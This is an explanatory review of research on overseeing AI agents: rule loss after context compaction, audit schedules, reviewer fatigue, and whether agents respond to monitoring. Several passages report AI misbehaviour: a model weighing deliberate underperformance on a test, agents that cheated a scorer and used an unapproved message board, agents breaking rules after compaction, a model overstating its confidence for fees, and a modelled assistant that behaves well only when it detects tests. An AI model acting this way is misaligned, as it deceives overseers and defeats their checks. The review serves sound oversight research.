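In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that a model's drift from its instructions levelled off as a conversation went on, although many people expect it to keep growing. In one of their tests, a model had to keep writing exactly three bullet points in a formal style while the user pressed for a chattier tone over eight turns. In another, models played shop or airline customers with fixed goals. At each turn, the researchers measured the divergence *D* between the model's probabilities for the next words and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task.

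They then fitted the change in divergence to its current level:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise.

If *b* is negative, large divergences tend to shrink, and divergence settles around −*a*/*b*. For one Llama model the estimated level was 20.4, and two reminders of the goal during the conversation lowered it to 17.6.

A negative *b* is weak evidence, however. Random fluctuation alone produces one, because a lower reading usually follows an unusually high one, even when the underlying trend is slowly upward. Eight turns with three fairly small or old models also provide little evidence about an agent that takes several hundred steps, and a model can settle at a level where it is consistently off task. The result counts against rapid, runaway drift in short conversations and suggests that reminders help.

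### Rules lost when an agent summarises its past

An agent's behaviour can also change during a long session. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. To keep a long session within this limit, the software around the model replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), coding agents typically do this when they have filled a set share of the window, such as 95%, and may do it many times in a long session. The model then works from the summary, and any rule the summary leaves out no longer restrains it.

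Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the effect on seven models. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continued with ordinary work, and ended with a request that broke the rule. With the rule in view, no model complied with the request. After one compaction, the models complied 30% of the time on average, and the two worst did so 59% of the time. The violation rate was 38% when the summary dropped the rule and zero when the summary kept it.

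The summary appears to cause the violations. When Chen gave one model a long, unshortened history that still contained the rule, the model committed no violations. A summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of cases, and adding the rule back to the same summary reduced the rate to zero. The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of tests using its own summaries and in 53% using DeepSeek's.

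Violations of arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 limit on purchases, rose the most, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. A refund limit is also an arbitrary company rule. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, but the violation rate was lower when summaries were longer, at 7% with 300 words compared with 28% with 15.

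Other experiments also found that agents break rules when compaction drops those rules from their history. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent had to clean up an inbox without deleting anything unless the user approved. It made no unauthorised deletions in 100 sessions before compaction, but made some in 30 of those sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the rule. Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports no violations when a shortened history kept the rules and a violation rate of 87% when it left them out.

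Heavier compression loses more of an agent's rules. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested a standard text-compression tool on the instructions for coding agents. The tool preserved 55% of the rules at the mildest setting, 18% at the middle one and 2% at the most severe. Adding software that looked for rules and put them back raised these figures to 83%, 65% and 60%, but the software missed rules that were not worded like commands.

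Compaction is therefore a jump that the overseer can anticipate, unlike Zara's in late May. The software can log each compaction, and a monitor can check the actions that follow it more closely. Preventing violations may take less effort than this extra checking. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that the software keeps out of the summary, or when the software reinserted the rule after each compaction. The refund agent is fairly safe if it starts a new session for each request. But if it works through a queue all day in one session, an overseer who audits only the first refunds of the morning could miss the problem.

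Models may also follow rules less reliably as a conversation gets longer, even without compaction. Chen cites Gamage (2026), which found that models became less likely to obey prohibitions in longer conversations. According to Chen, Gamage's explanation is that the model's attention is spread over more text. An overseer who keeps rules from being lost at compaction would still have to check the late stages of long sessions.

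### A simulated decline

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects from 847 simulated workflows that the success rate of groups of cooperating agents falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative decline of 42%. Detectable drift begins after a median of 73 interactions and speeds up later. These are the only figures here for decline over hundreds of interactions, and they would justify very frequent reviews if they held for deployed agents.

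Rath modelled agents with what the paper calls the behavioural characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models, then scored each simulated system on a stability index that combines 12 measures, including the consistency of its answers, its use of tools and how often people had to step in. The acceleration is a property of the simulation, and simulating more workflows would not show that real agents behave the same way. The paper's small *p*-values show only that chance variation between simulated runs does not explain the differences. The methods section makes clear that both the workflows and the passage of time were simulated, although the limitations section describes the data as coming from financial services applications observed for up to 18 months.

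The 42% figure also comes from comparing systems with a stability score below 0.70 to systems scoring above 0.85, not from measuring a typical system before and after drift. Some of the difference follows from how Rath defines the groups. A high rate of human intervention lowers the stability score, so the low-scoring group tends to need more intervention, and the paper reports that it needs about three times as much. An overseer could use the list of 12 measures to decide what to record, but should not use the results to estimate a drift rate.

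### Whether failures cluster early

The taper is most useful if an agent is most likely to fail soon after release. Engineers often see this pattern in machines, because manufacturing defects show up early and the machines that survive are more reliable. None of the studies above follows a group of AI agents from release and reports failures by age. The closest data are on medical devices that use AI, such as software that helps doctors read scans.

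Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices cleared in the United States with recall records. Sixty devices had 182 recalls between them, and 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. That percentage somewhat exaggerates the early risk, because recently cleared devices have had time only for early recalls and a device with several recalls is counted several times. The share of devices with no recall yet, which avoids both problems, was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. These figures imply that the risk of a first recall was about 3.4% in the first year, 1.6% a year over the next two and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

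A later study found a different pattern. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled, after a median of 458 days. Using a statistical model that accounts for differences between devices, they estimated that a typical device without a clinical study has a 0.42% risk of recall by 30 days and a 4.91% risk by 365 days. The longer period has about 12 times as many days and nearly 12 times the risk, so the risk per day is almost constant. The estimates are imprecise, with the one-year figure ranging from 1.6% to 16.8%.

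Differences between devices may explain why the risk falls in one study and stays level in the other. If 10 of 100 agents each have a 50% chance of failing in any year and the other 90 never fail, about five will fail in the first year and two or three in the second, though no agent has improved. Lee and colleagues' survival figures cover all devices together and would show this kind of decline, whereas Ren and colleagues' model removes at least some of it by comparing similar devices. The learning argument for a taper holds in either case, but a good first year would not mean that the agent had become safer.

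Device recalls are an imperfect proxy for agent failures. A recall's date shows when the manufacturer acted, which may be long after the fault first did harm. Time to recall is measured from clearance, when few hospitals may be using the device. Many of the devices also include hardware, whereas an agent is much closer to standalone software. Ren and colleagues report recalls for 12.1% of products that combine hardware and software, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues did not count software updates unless manufacturers had labelled them as recalls, but vendors usually repair agents with updates.

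The link between recalls and testing may carry over to agents better than the timing of recalls does. In Lee and colleagues' study, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type and other differences. Similarly, an agent that has been tested little on the overseer's own work probably needs a longer period of heavy auditing than one that has already handled thousands of comparable cases.

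Zara's record does not show whether agents fail most at the start, because the ratings begin in late March 2026 and Zara may already have been conducting interviews by then. Critical failures were more than twice as common in early May as when the ratings began. If auditing had tapered from the first ratings, it would have been decreasing during that rise. Restarting the taper after the 12 April update would have kept auditing heavy through most of the rise.

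## Whether AI agents respond to monitoring as the models assume

A constant audit rate suits someone like the shop's contractor, who reads refund requests because an audit might follow. The models that support a constant rate assume that the monitored party can tell or guess how closely the overseer is watching, cares about what follows an audit, and stays in place long enough to face the consequences. An AI agent may meet all, some or none of these conditions, and how to interpret its clean record depends on which ones it meets.

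### The three conditions

A contractor that processes refunds learns the audit rate from experience, because its staff notice if one refund in twenty comes back with questions. An AI agent that starts a new session for every refund request has no memory of past audits. If the overseer halves the audit rate without announcing it, the agent sees no change to react to. To influence the agent, the overseer would have to state the rate in its instructions, give it a memory of earlier audits or arrange for its training to include audits. The agent might also guess from the task itself that someone is checking, for instance because a request looks like a test.

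It is less obvious what it would mean for an agent to care about consequences. A refund agent gains nothing by approving a request without reading it. But if its developers rewarded quick decisions in training, it may approve requests too readily, as though it gained from this. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) use "incentive" to mean that training has made a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

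Audits usually come after an agent's session has ended, when the session can no longer be penalised. If a reviewer finds on Thursday that Monday's refund was wrong, the shop can cancel the contract or the vendor can retrain the model, but the consequences fall on the vendor or on a later version of the agent.

Three kinds of agent therefore need separate treatment. An agent that simply makes mistakes fails at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching, so the conditions do not matter for it. An agent trained against an auditor carries the effects of past audits in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but new audits do not affect it until someone retrains it. An agent that behaves differently when it believes someone is watching can at least guess when that is, and it may behave well only then.

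### Training against an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues train two language models together, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides which answers to check. In their model, the solver's problem is the same as the contractor's. With the contractor's figures, being caught costs the solver $20 in total, and auditing 5% of its answers is enough to make it careful.

The auditor has incentives too. Let *C* be its reward for catching a bad answer, *k* the cost of an audit, and *F* an extra cost when the audited answer turns out to be sound. If a share *s* of answers is sound, auditing is worthwhile for the auditor when

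(1 − *s*)*C* − *sF* > *k*, that is, when *s* < (*C* − *k*)/(*C* + *F*).

With a $200 reward, a $2 audit and no extra cost, the limit is 99%. Once fewer than 1% of answers are bad, auditing costs the auditor more than it earns, so training makes checking rarer. The solver then gains from carelessness again, and bad answers increase until auditing is worthwhile. An overseer who decides each week whether audits are worth the money falls into the same cycle, but here checking declines without anyone deciding to reduce it, because training no longer rewards it.

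Agarwal and colleagues show that the auditor and the solver can reach an equilibrium only if both randomise their behaviour. In this example, the auditor would check 5% of answers and 1% of answers would be bad. Doubling the solver's total loss from $20 to $40 would halve the audit rate to 2.5% but leave 1% of answers bad, because the share of bad answers depends only on the auditor's rewards. To halve that share, the designer would have to raise the auditor's reward for a catch to $400. Even then, training does not reliably settle at the equilibrium.

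Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards as training proceeds. A program picks one of eight reward schemes, trains both models under it for a while and measures the results on fresh problems. It gradually picks the schemes that do best more often. In a test with a small coding model, the solver either wrote a program or declined the problem, and the auditor either wrote one test to expose a bug or let the program pass. Under the changing rewards, the share of all attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. That share ended between 60% and 62% under two fixed reward schemes and when the solver trained alone.

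The researchers did only one training run per method, so chance may explain part of the gap. The solver also became more cautious. On 400 problems from another benchmark, it gave wrong answers to 57%, compared with 84% under the simpler fixed scheme. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and it scored worse there than the model the researchers had started from on their measure of value, which rewards correct programs most. A refund agent trained this way might make fewer mistakes by sending more claims to staff.

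The experiment is evidence that auditing during training can change what a model does later. It does not show that a deployed model responds to a change in the audit rate, and a model with fixed weights and no information about the change could not respond to it. Most overseers rent a model from a vendor, so their audits shape its behaviour only if the findings reach the next round of training. Any deterrent effect then arrives with an update, perhaps months later. For this purpose, covering every kind of task matters much more than the timing of the audits, because training could favour mistakes in the kinds that nobody examines.

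### When trust makes misconduct more attractive

A good reputation should deter cheating, because its owner has more to lose, but it also brings more business and so more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study which effect is stronger in markets where software agents sell services and their controllers can abandon one identity and create another. Some blockchain systems work this way, recording an agent's history publicly without tying it to an identified person or firm.

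Suppose an agent's clients entrust it with some amount of business each period, at most $1,000. It earns 6% in fees and could steal 70%. After a theft it would pay $50 to start again under a new name, with $10 of business. If it values a dollar next period at 90 cents today, and its reputation changes very slowly, the equations of Gatta and colleagues give these totals:

| Business each period | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and restarting |
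|---|---|---|
| $400 | $240 | $235 |
| $500 | $300 | $305 |

The agent is honest while it is small and steals once its business passes about $446. It can steal 70 cents per dollar of business now, while the future fees on that dollar are worth 0.06/(1 − 0.9), or 60 cents. A more patient agent, which values next period's dollar at 95 cents, would value those fees at $1.20, so a better reputation would strengthen its reason to be honest.

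A deposit can restore the agent's reason to stay honest. In the example, the agent stays honest at every size if it must put up 20% of its current business and loses the money when it cheats, provided that tying up the deposit costs it 3% of the sum each period. But larger deposits make business less profitable, which reduces the effort an honest agent puts into quality. Gatta and colleagues find that forcing a cheating agent to restart generally deters cheating more than attaching a bad rating to its old identity, because the old identity keeps some of its long track record.

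These results come from theory and numerical solutions, not data from a real market. The party that stands to gain is whoever controls the agent, which may not be the software itself. A shop that buys its refund agent from an established vendor is in a stronger position, because the vendor cannot easily change its name and escape a contract. Where the controller is anonymous, reducing monitoring over time is risky, because the overseer entrusts more to the agent and checks it less just when it becomes worthwhile for the controller to leave with the money.

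Trust can also encourage an agent to exaggerate its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that knows whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. A user then decides whether to delegate the task for a fee or do it herself. She does not know how able or honest the agent is, and she sees how well it performs only if she delegates.

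Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by fee-seeking agents cannot be an equilibrium of their two-period game. If the user believed that every high report was honest, she would attribute a failure to bad luck, and the agent would lose nothing by bluffing. More trust makes the problem worse. A fee-seeking agent always reports high confidence if its reputation can survive a failure, but if one failure would end the user's trust, it has to weigh today's fee against the next. If a hard task succeeds 15% of the time, a bluff has an 85% chance of losing the agent its next fee, so bluffing every time is worthwhile only if the agent values today's fee at more than 85% of the next one.

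Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks. That rate was higher when the user trusted the model more, and it rose by 12 to 16 percentage points when the value of today's fee passed the 85% threshold. When the model expected the two reports to have different payoffs, it chose the one it expected to pay more 95% of the time. This is fairly direct evidence that a language model can act on later consequences when its instructions describe them, but weaker evidence about ordinary deployments, where no one asks the agent to earn fees.

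The model also underestimated how likely the user was to delegate after a high report, putting the chance at 68% on average when she was certain to do so. An overseer who hopes to deter an agent by announcing an audit rate should expect a similar error, because the agent would act on its own estimate of the risk.

In another test, with real mathematics questions, the model had to judge its own chances of being right. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from about 10 to 19 percentage points when it played the game, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. This matters if an overseer saves money by auditing only the refunds the agent says it is unsure about. If 100 of the week's 1,000 refunds were hard and the agent bluffed at the rate in the main experiment, 56 of the hard refunds would escape review.

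*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) reaches a result more favourable to relaxed monitoring. In its simulated population, pairs of players choose to cooperate or defect in each of about 50 rounds. Checking the other player's move costs a quarter of what each player earns from mutual cooperation. A trusting player checks every round until its partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, then checks at random in a quarter of the rounds. If it discovers a defection, it permanently returns to checking every round and answers each defection with a defection. Exploiters cooperate until their partner trusts them, then defect. Over time, players copy those who earn more.

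When Perret and colleagues added the trusting and exploiting strategies together, cooperation increased in games with a strong temptation to defect, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who check every round lose so much of their payoff to checking that they fall behind defectors. Occasional checkers lose less and keep much of the protection, and they also miss some honest mistakes that would otherwise set off retaliation. But cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was lower when the trusting players checked only 4% of rounds instead of 25%. By the model's formula, an exploiter can defect for about four rounds before being checked at the 25% rate, and about 21 rounds at the 4% rate.

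This supports tapering oversight while keeping a minimum level of auditing, for parties that lose something lasting when a check exposes them. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiting strategy to an AI system that behaves well until its developer relaxes oversight. Such a system may have no future rewards to lose, and it does not adopt more successful strategies by copying its neighbours. If buyers drop agents that fail audits, the market might still select for good behaviour in a similar way among vendors and their models over years.

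The 4% figure does not transfer directly to the refund agent either, because relationships in the simulation are much shorter. With 45 random audits a week, an agent that began approving every request improperly would handle about 22 refunds before one was audited. That is nearly half a relationship in the simulation but only a few hours' work for the refund agent.

### Evidence that models notice tests

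In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently, and a single training run cannot establish how common such a rise is. Still, the result shows that overseers cannot treat a model's ability to notice tests as fixed, since further training may increase it.

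If a model failed in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it noticed a test, its measured failure rate would be 4.9% if it noticed 2% of tests and 4.0% if it noticed 20.6%. That error is modest for routine mistakes. It would be much larger if the model noticed mainly the tests of serious misconduct, which can look contrived.

In at least one published case, a model changed the answers it planned to give because it thought it was being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, during a biology test. The accompanying documents stated that a high score would prevent its deployment. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and answered correctly. An evaluator who saw only the final answers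 would not have known that the model had considered underperforming.

In a much larger episode in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the findings under the same title. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then worked together for several days to trick the scorer into accepting the results. About 1,200 agents ran in separate sandboxes but used an unapproved message board.

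These agents did respond to a check, but not as the deterrence models predict. The contractor can only read a request or skip it, but the agents could also target the check itself. Putting the scorer beyond their reach might have removed that option, but scoring more often would not have. The shared board also weakens the argument that short sessions prevent agents from planning ahead, since a group that keeps common notes can pursue an aim for longer than any of its members runs. However, the agents' task in this test was to break into systems, and their scores depended on it, so the test is poor evidence of how often an agent that handles refunds would do anything similar.

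### What a clean record shows

Kovařík and colleagues use an example to show how the kinds of agent differ. A company runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, only if every test is clean, deploys it for 10,000 uses. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would sometimes insert security flaws on purpose.

If a misaligned assistant inserted flaws in a fixed 1% of tasks, it would pass all 1,000 tests less than once in 20,000 attempts, so a clean record would be almost conclusive. The same calculation applies to an agent that only makes mistakes, and it is why the learning argument for tapering audits works. It does no harm here if the agent knows it is being observed, so the overseer can audit heavily and openly at launch, then reduce auditing to a minimum level, with further reviews after changes.

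When an agent has been trained against an auditor, clean results while it knows it is being observed show that the training worked on tasks like those the auditor covered. These results are good evidence about similar work while the weights stay the same, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar work, as the coding model's poor overall result on new problems suggests. The same taper is reasonable as long as the overseer samples each kind of task and restarts the heavy phase when the vendor retrains the model or the work changes. If the audit findings feed into training, the overseer also has to keep rewarding the auditor for checking after violations become rare.

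If a misaligned assistant can always tell a test from real use, it can pass every test and misbehave afterwards. A thousand clean tests then leave the company's estimate at its initial 50%, because they show that the assistant can do the work properly but not whether it will do so in real use. Three weeks of full auditing have the same defect if the agent can recognise them as a trial, and so do reviews on announced days.

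The result changes if the assistant cannot distinguish tests from real use. It must then choose one rate of misbehaviour, *p*, for both. If it values only the flaws it inserts after deployment, it chooses the *p* that maximises

(1 − *p*)^1,000 × 10,000*p*,

which is its chance of passing the tests times the number of flaws afterwards. The best choice is *p* = 1/1,001. It passes 37% of the time and then inserts about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. A clean record lowers the company's estimate that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to about 27%. With 10,000 tests the chance of passing would still be 37%, but the assistant would insert only about one flaw. Additional tests would limit the damage without making detection more likely.

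Tests this realistic are hard to build, and Kovařík and colleagues show that even occasional clues can make them useless. If real work sometimes contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, a misaligned system may do best to behave well until it sees one, and more tests then reveal nothing. Random audits of finished work avoid this problem because the refunds are real and the sample is drawn only after the agent has handled them, so the agent cannot save its good behaviour for the audited ones. The audits give a fair estimate of its failure rate even if the prospect of being caught does not deter it. However, they count only failures that the reviewers can recognise, so an agent that limits itself to harm they would miss or excuse will keep a clean record under any audit schedule.

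If an agent behaves differently when it believes it is being watched, the overseer should therefore audit a constant share of its work, chosen at random after the work is done. The main reason for this schedule is that it helps the overseer measure how the agent behaves. None of these studies varied an announced audit rate and recorded how often a deployed agent broke its rules, so nobody knows whether a 5% rate would deter an agent as it deters the contractor. If the overseer lowers the rate and the agent can find out, the earlier record no longer applies, because it shows how the agent behaved under closer monitoring.

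An overseer will seldom know in advance which kind of agent it has. The shop could look for a difference by comparing the failure rate in an announced review with the rate in random audits of similar refunds from ordinary weeks. If the failure rate is clearly higher in the random audits, the overseer should disregard the clean record from the announced reviews and keep the rate of random audits constant. If the failure rates are similar, it is safer to count both kinds of audit when deciding whether to reduce auditing, at least for failures that reviewers can see.

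## Whether the checkers stay attentive

An audit can come back clean because the refund was sound or because the reviewer missed the fault. The calculation in which an overseer stops after 90 clean audits assumed a reviewer who misses nothing. With such a reviewer, an agent that fails in a tenth of its refunds would pass 90 audits in a row about once in 13,000 attempts. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of failures, the share of dangerous commands that human testers caught in a 2026 experiment, the same agent would pass 29% of the time.

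Reviewers can become less attentive even when the number of audits stays the same. An overseer who decides to cut audits from 1,000 a week to 45 knows the new rate and can reverse the cut, but fading attention doesn't appear in the log, which still records 45 audits a week. The reviewers find fewer failures, and the overseer may mistake this for an improvement in the agent and cut the audits again.

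An overseer who knew that the reviewers were inattentive could compensate with more audits. For the agent that develops one new fault a year, having reviewers who catch 13.6% of failures raises the best audit floor from about 44 audits a week to about 119, and the total cost from about $9,100 a year to $24,700. The extra audits might also tire the reviewers further.

### How experienced users supervise an agent

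Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that as people gain experience with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, they more often let it act without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more often. At the time of the study, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

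Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of method, from approving actions to watching and intervening. Users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong, whereas those who approve every step have little need to interrupt because they can refuse the next action. If users had stopped paying attention, interruptions should have become rarer.

That interpretation is plausible, but an interruption does not always mean that the user spotted a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had all the help they needed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which require more human input. Because both rates are averages over many people, a vigilant minority could account for the interruptions while others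 approve everything without watching.

The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have wanted an independent agent from the start, while people who distrusted it may have given up earlier. Part of the increase may also come from users finding the setting they would have chosen on the first day, since everyone began with manual approval.

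People were also less involved in more complex work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Convenience drives this reduction in checking, which leaves the least supervision on tasks with the most steps where something can go wrong.

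### A planted dangerous command

Usage data cannot show how many mistakes people miss, because nobody knows how many were made. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by planting a mistake. Auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automated check, which blocks agent actions that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment.

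Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. The testers refused only six commands that the check let through, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the check alone.

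Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it placed the commands at random. If it did not, part of the drop could come from testers who clicked through many requests quickly. Fatigue is also the smaller part of the problem, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session.

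Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to justify making that product the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment rather than on their own code, so they had little to lose and might have read less carefully than a developer whose own database was at risk. Approving a command with one click is also much less thorough than a four-minute audit of a refund, so the 13.6% does not measure the detection rate for audits.

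Anthropic's data from real sessions, in which users worked on their own projects, support the same conclusion. They are weaker evidence because the users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

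### What reviewers notice about their own attention

Reviewers often cannot tell that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each work on six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an error that the supplied tests caught, and in the remaining two it had one that they missed. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

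The programmers fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer therefore cannot find weak audits by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was a better guide. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Skill in the programming language also helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

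Programmers seemed to be more attentive after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Programmers caught 28% of hidden errors in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their results. No group continued without feedback, so practice may explain some of that gain.

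Many users know that their attention declines. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful with such requests over time, and 31.8% said they stepped back after an agent had performed reliably. Stepping back after reliable performance is something like a taper, but becoming less careful over time may simply be habit. One interviewee said "I stopped caring" about familiar requests, and another described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours.

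In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they still check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than routine ones. However, the respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that such self-reports are a poor guide to what people detect.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it can also come from fatigue or a deadline. Fatigue and deadlines can also distort the correction rates that some promotion schemes use.

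### Why vigilance costs more as failures become rarer

Reviewers who can approve cases without reading them face the same incentive problem as the shop's contractor. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, in which the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a more general version of the mathematics.

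Suppose that a reviewer receives a bonus *R* whenever the final decision on a refund is right. The agent fails with probability *p*, and reading the case costs the reviewer $2 worth of effort but catches any failure. Without reading, the reviewer still earns the bonus whenever the agent was right. Reading raises the chance of a bonus only by *p*, so it is worthwhile when

*pR* ≥ $2, that is, when *R* ≥ $2/*p*.

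The bonus must rise from $20 at a failure rate of 10% to $200 at 1% and $2,000 at 0.1%. The overseer pays it on almost every refund, because the agent is usually right anyway. At a failure rate of 1%, a hundred audits a week would cost about $20,000 in bonuses to prevent an average of $200 in losses.

Auditing only some of the answers doesn't solve the problem, because the bonus on each audited answer must then be larger. Yin and colleagues prove that no pay rule based only on whether final answers are right can avoid this problem. If reviewers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment under any such rule must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p* as the failure rate *p* falls. When *p* falls from 1% to 0.01%, the logarithm only doubles, while 1/*p* rises a hundredfold.

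The proof doesn't consider paying the reviewer for each failure they correct, which the shop can do if it keeps a record of the agent's original decision. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the reward would have to be $2,000, but the shop would pay it only once in a thousand refunds, an average of $2 per refund. A reviewer might work for months between rewards, and few people would accept pay that depended so heavily on luck.

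According to the Wharton summary, a firm facing this problem may delay adopting the better system, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers can concentrate on the weak ones. For the refund agent, paying for vigilance might make sense for disputed charges even if it doesn't for lost parcels.

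The idea that better AI can make people try less is older than AI agents. Stanford GSB (2020) describes a model by the economist Susan Athey in which improving the AI can hurt a firm because people put in less effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this idea with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés, randomly varying the quality of the AI recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and judged applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters.

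The experiment compared AI systems of different quality rather than one that improved over time. Still, it suggests that as failures become rare, an overseer who tapers audits may also do each remaining audit less carefully. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that a worker's effort depends on how capable the worker believes the AI to be, so a reputation for reliability could reduce care even when the agent has become worse.

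### Checkers that are AI models

An AI checker does not get bored the way a person does. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted. Judge models still make errors, particularly on long tasks, and they can become less strict with an agent that has a good record if they have access to that record.

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen (2026) measured this with a game in which four agents each know one part of a password and must assemble all four parts to escape. In every round, an agent can pay a coin to check another part, submit a password or pass. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if no agent submits a password, one chosen at random dies. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth to be right or wrong on a fixed schedule. The table gives the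 average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Fourth agent always right | Fourth agent wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The first four models checked roughly 60% to 85% less when they could remember a reliable partner. After one early failure, most of them kept checking more than they would have with a partner that was always right, even though ten correct games followed. Chen concludes that trust recovers more slowly than it forms. Sonnet is an exception on this measure because its total hardly changed.

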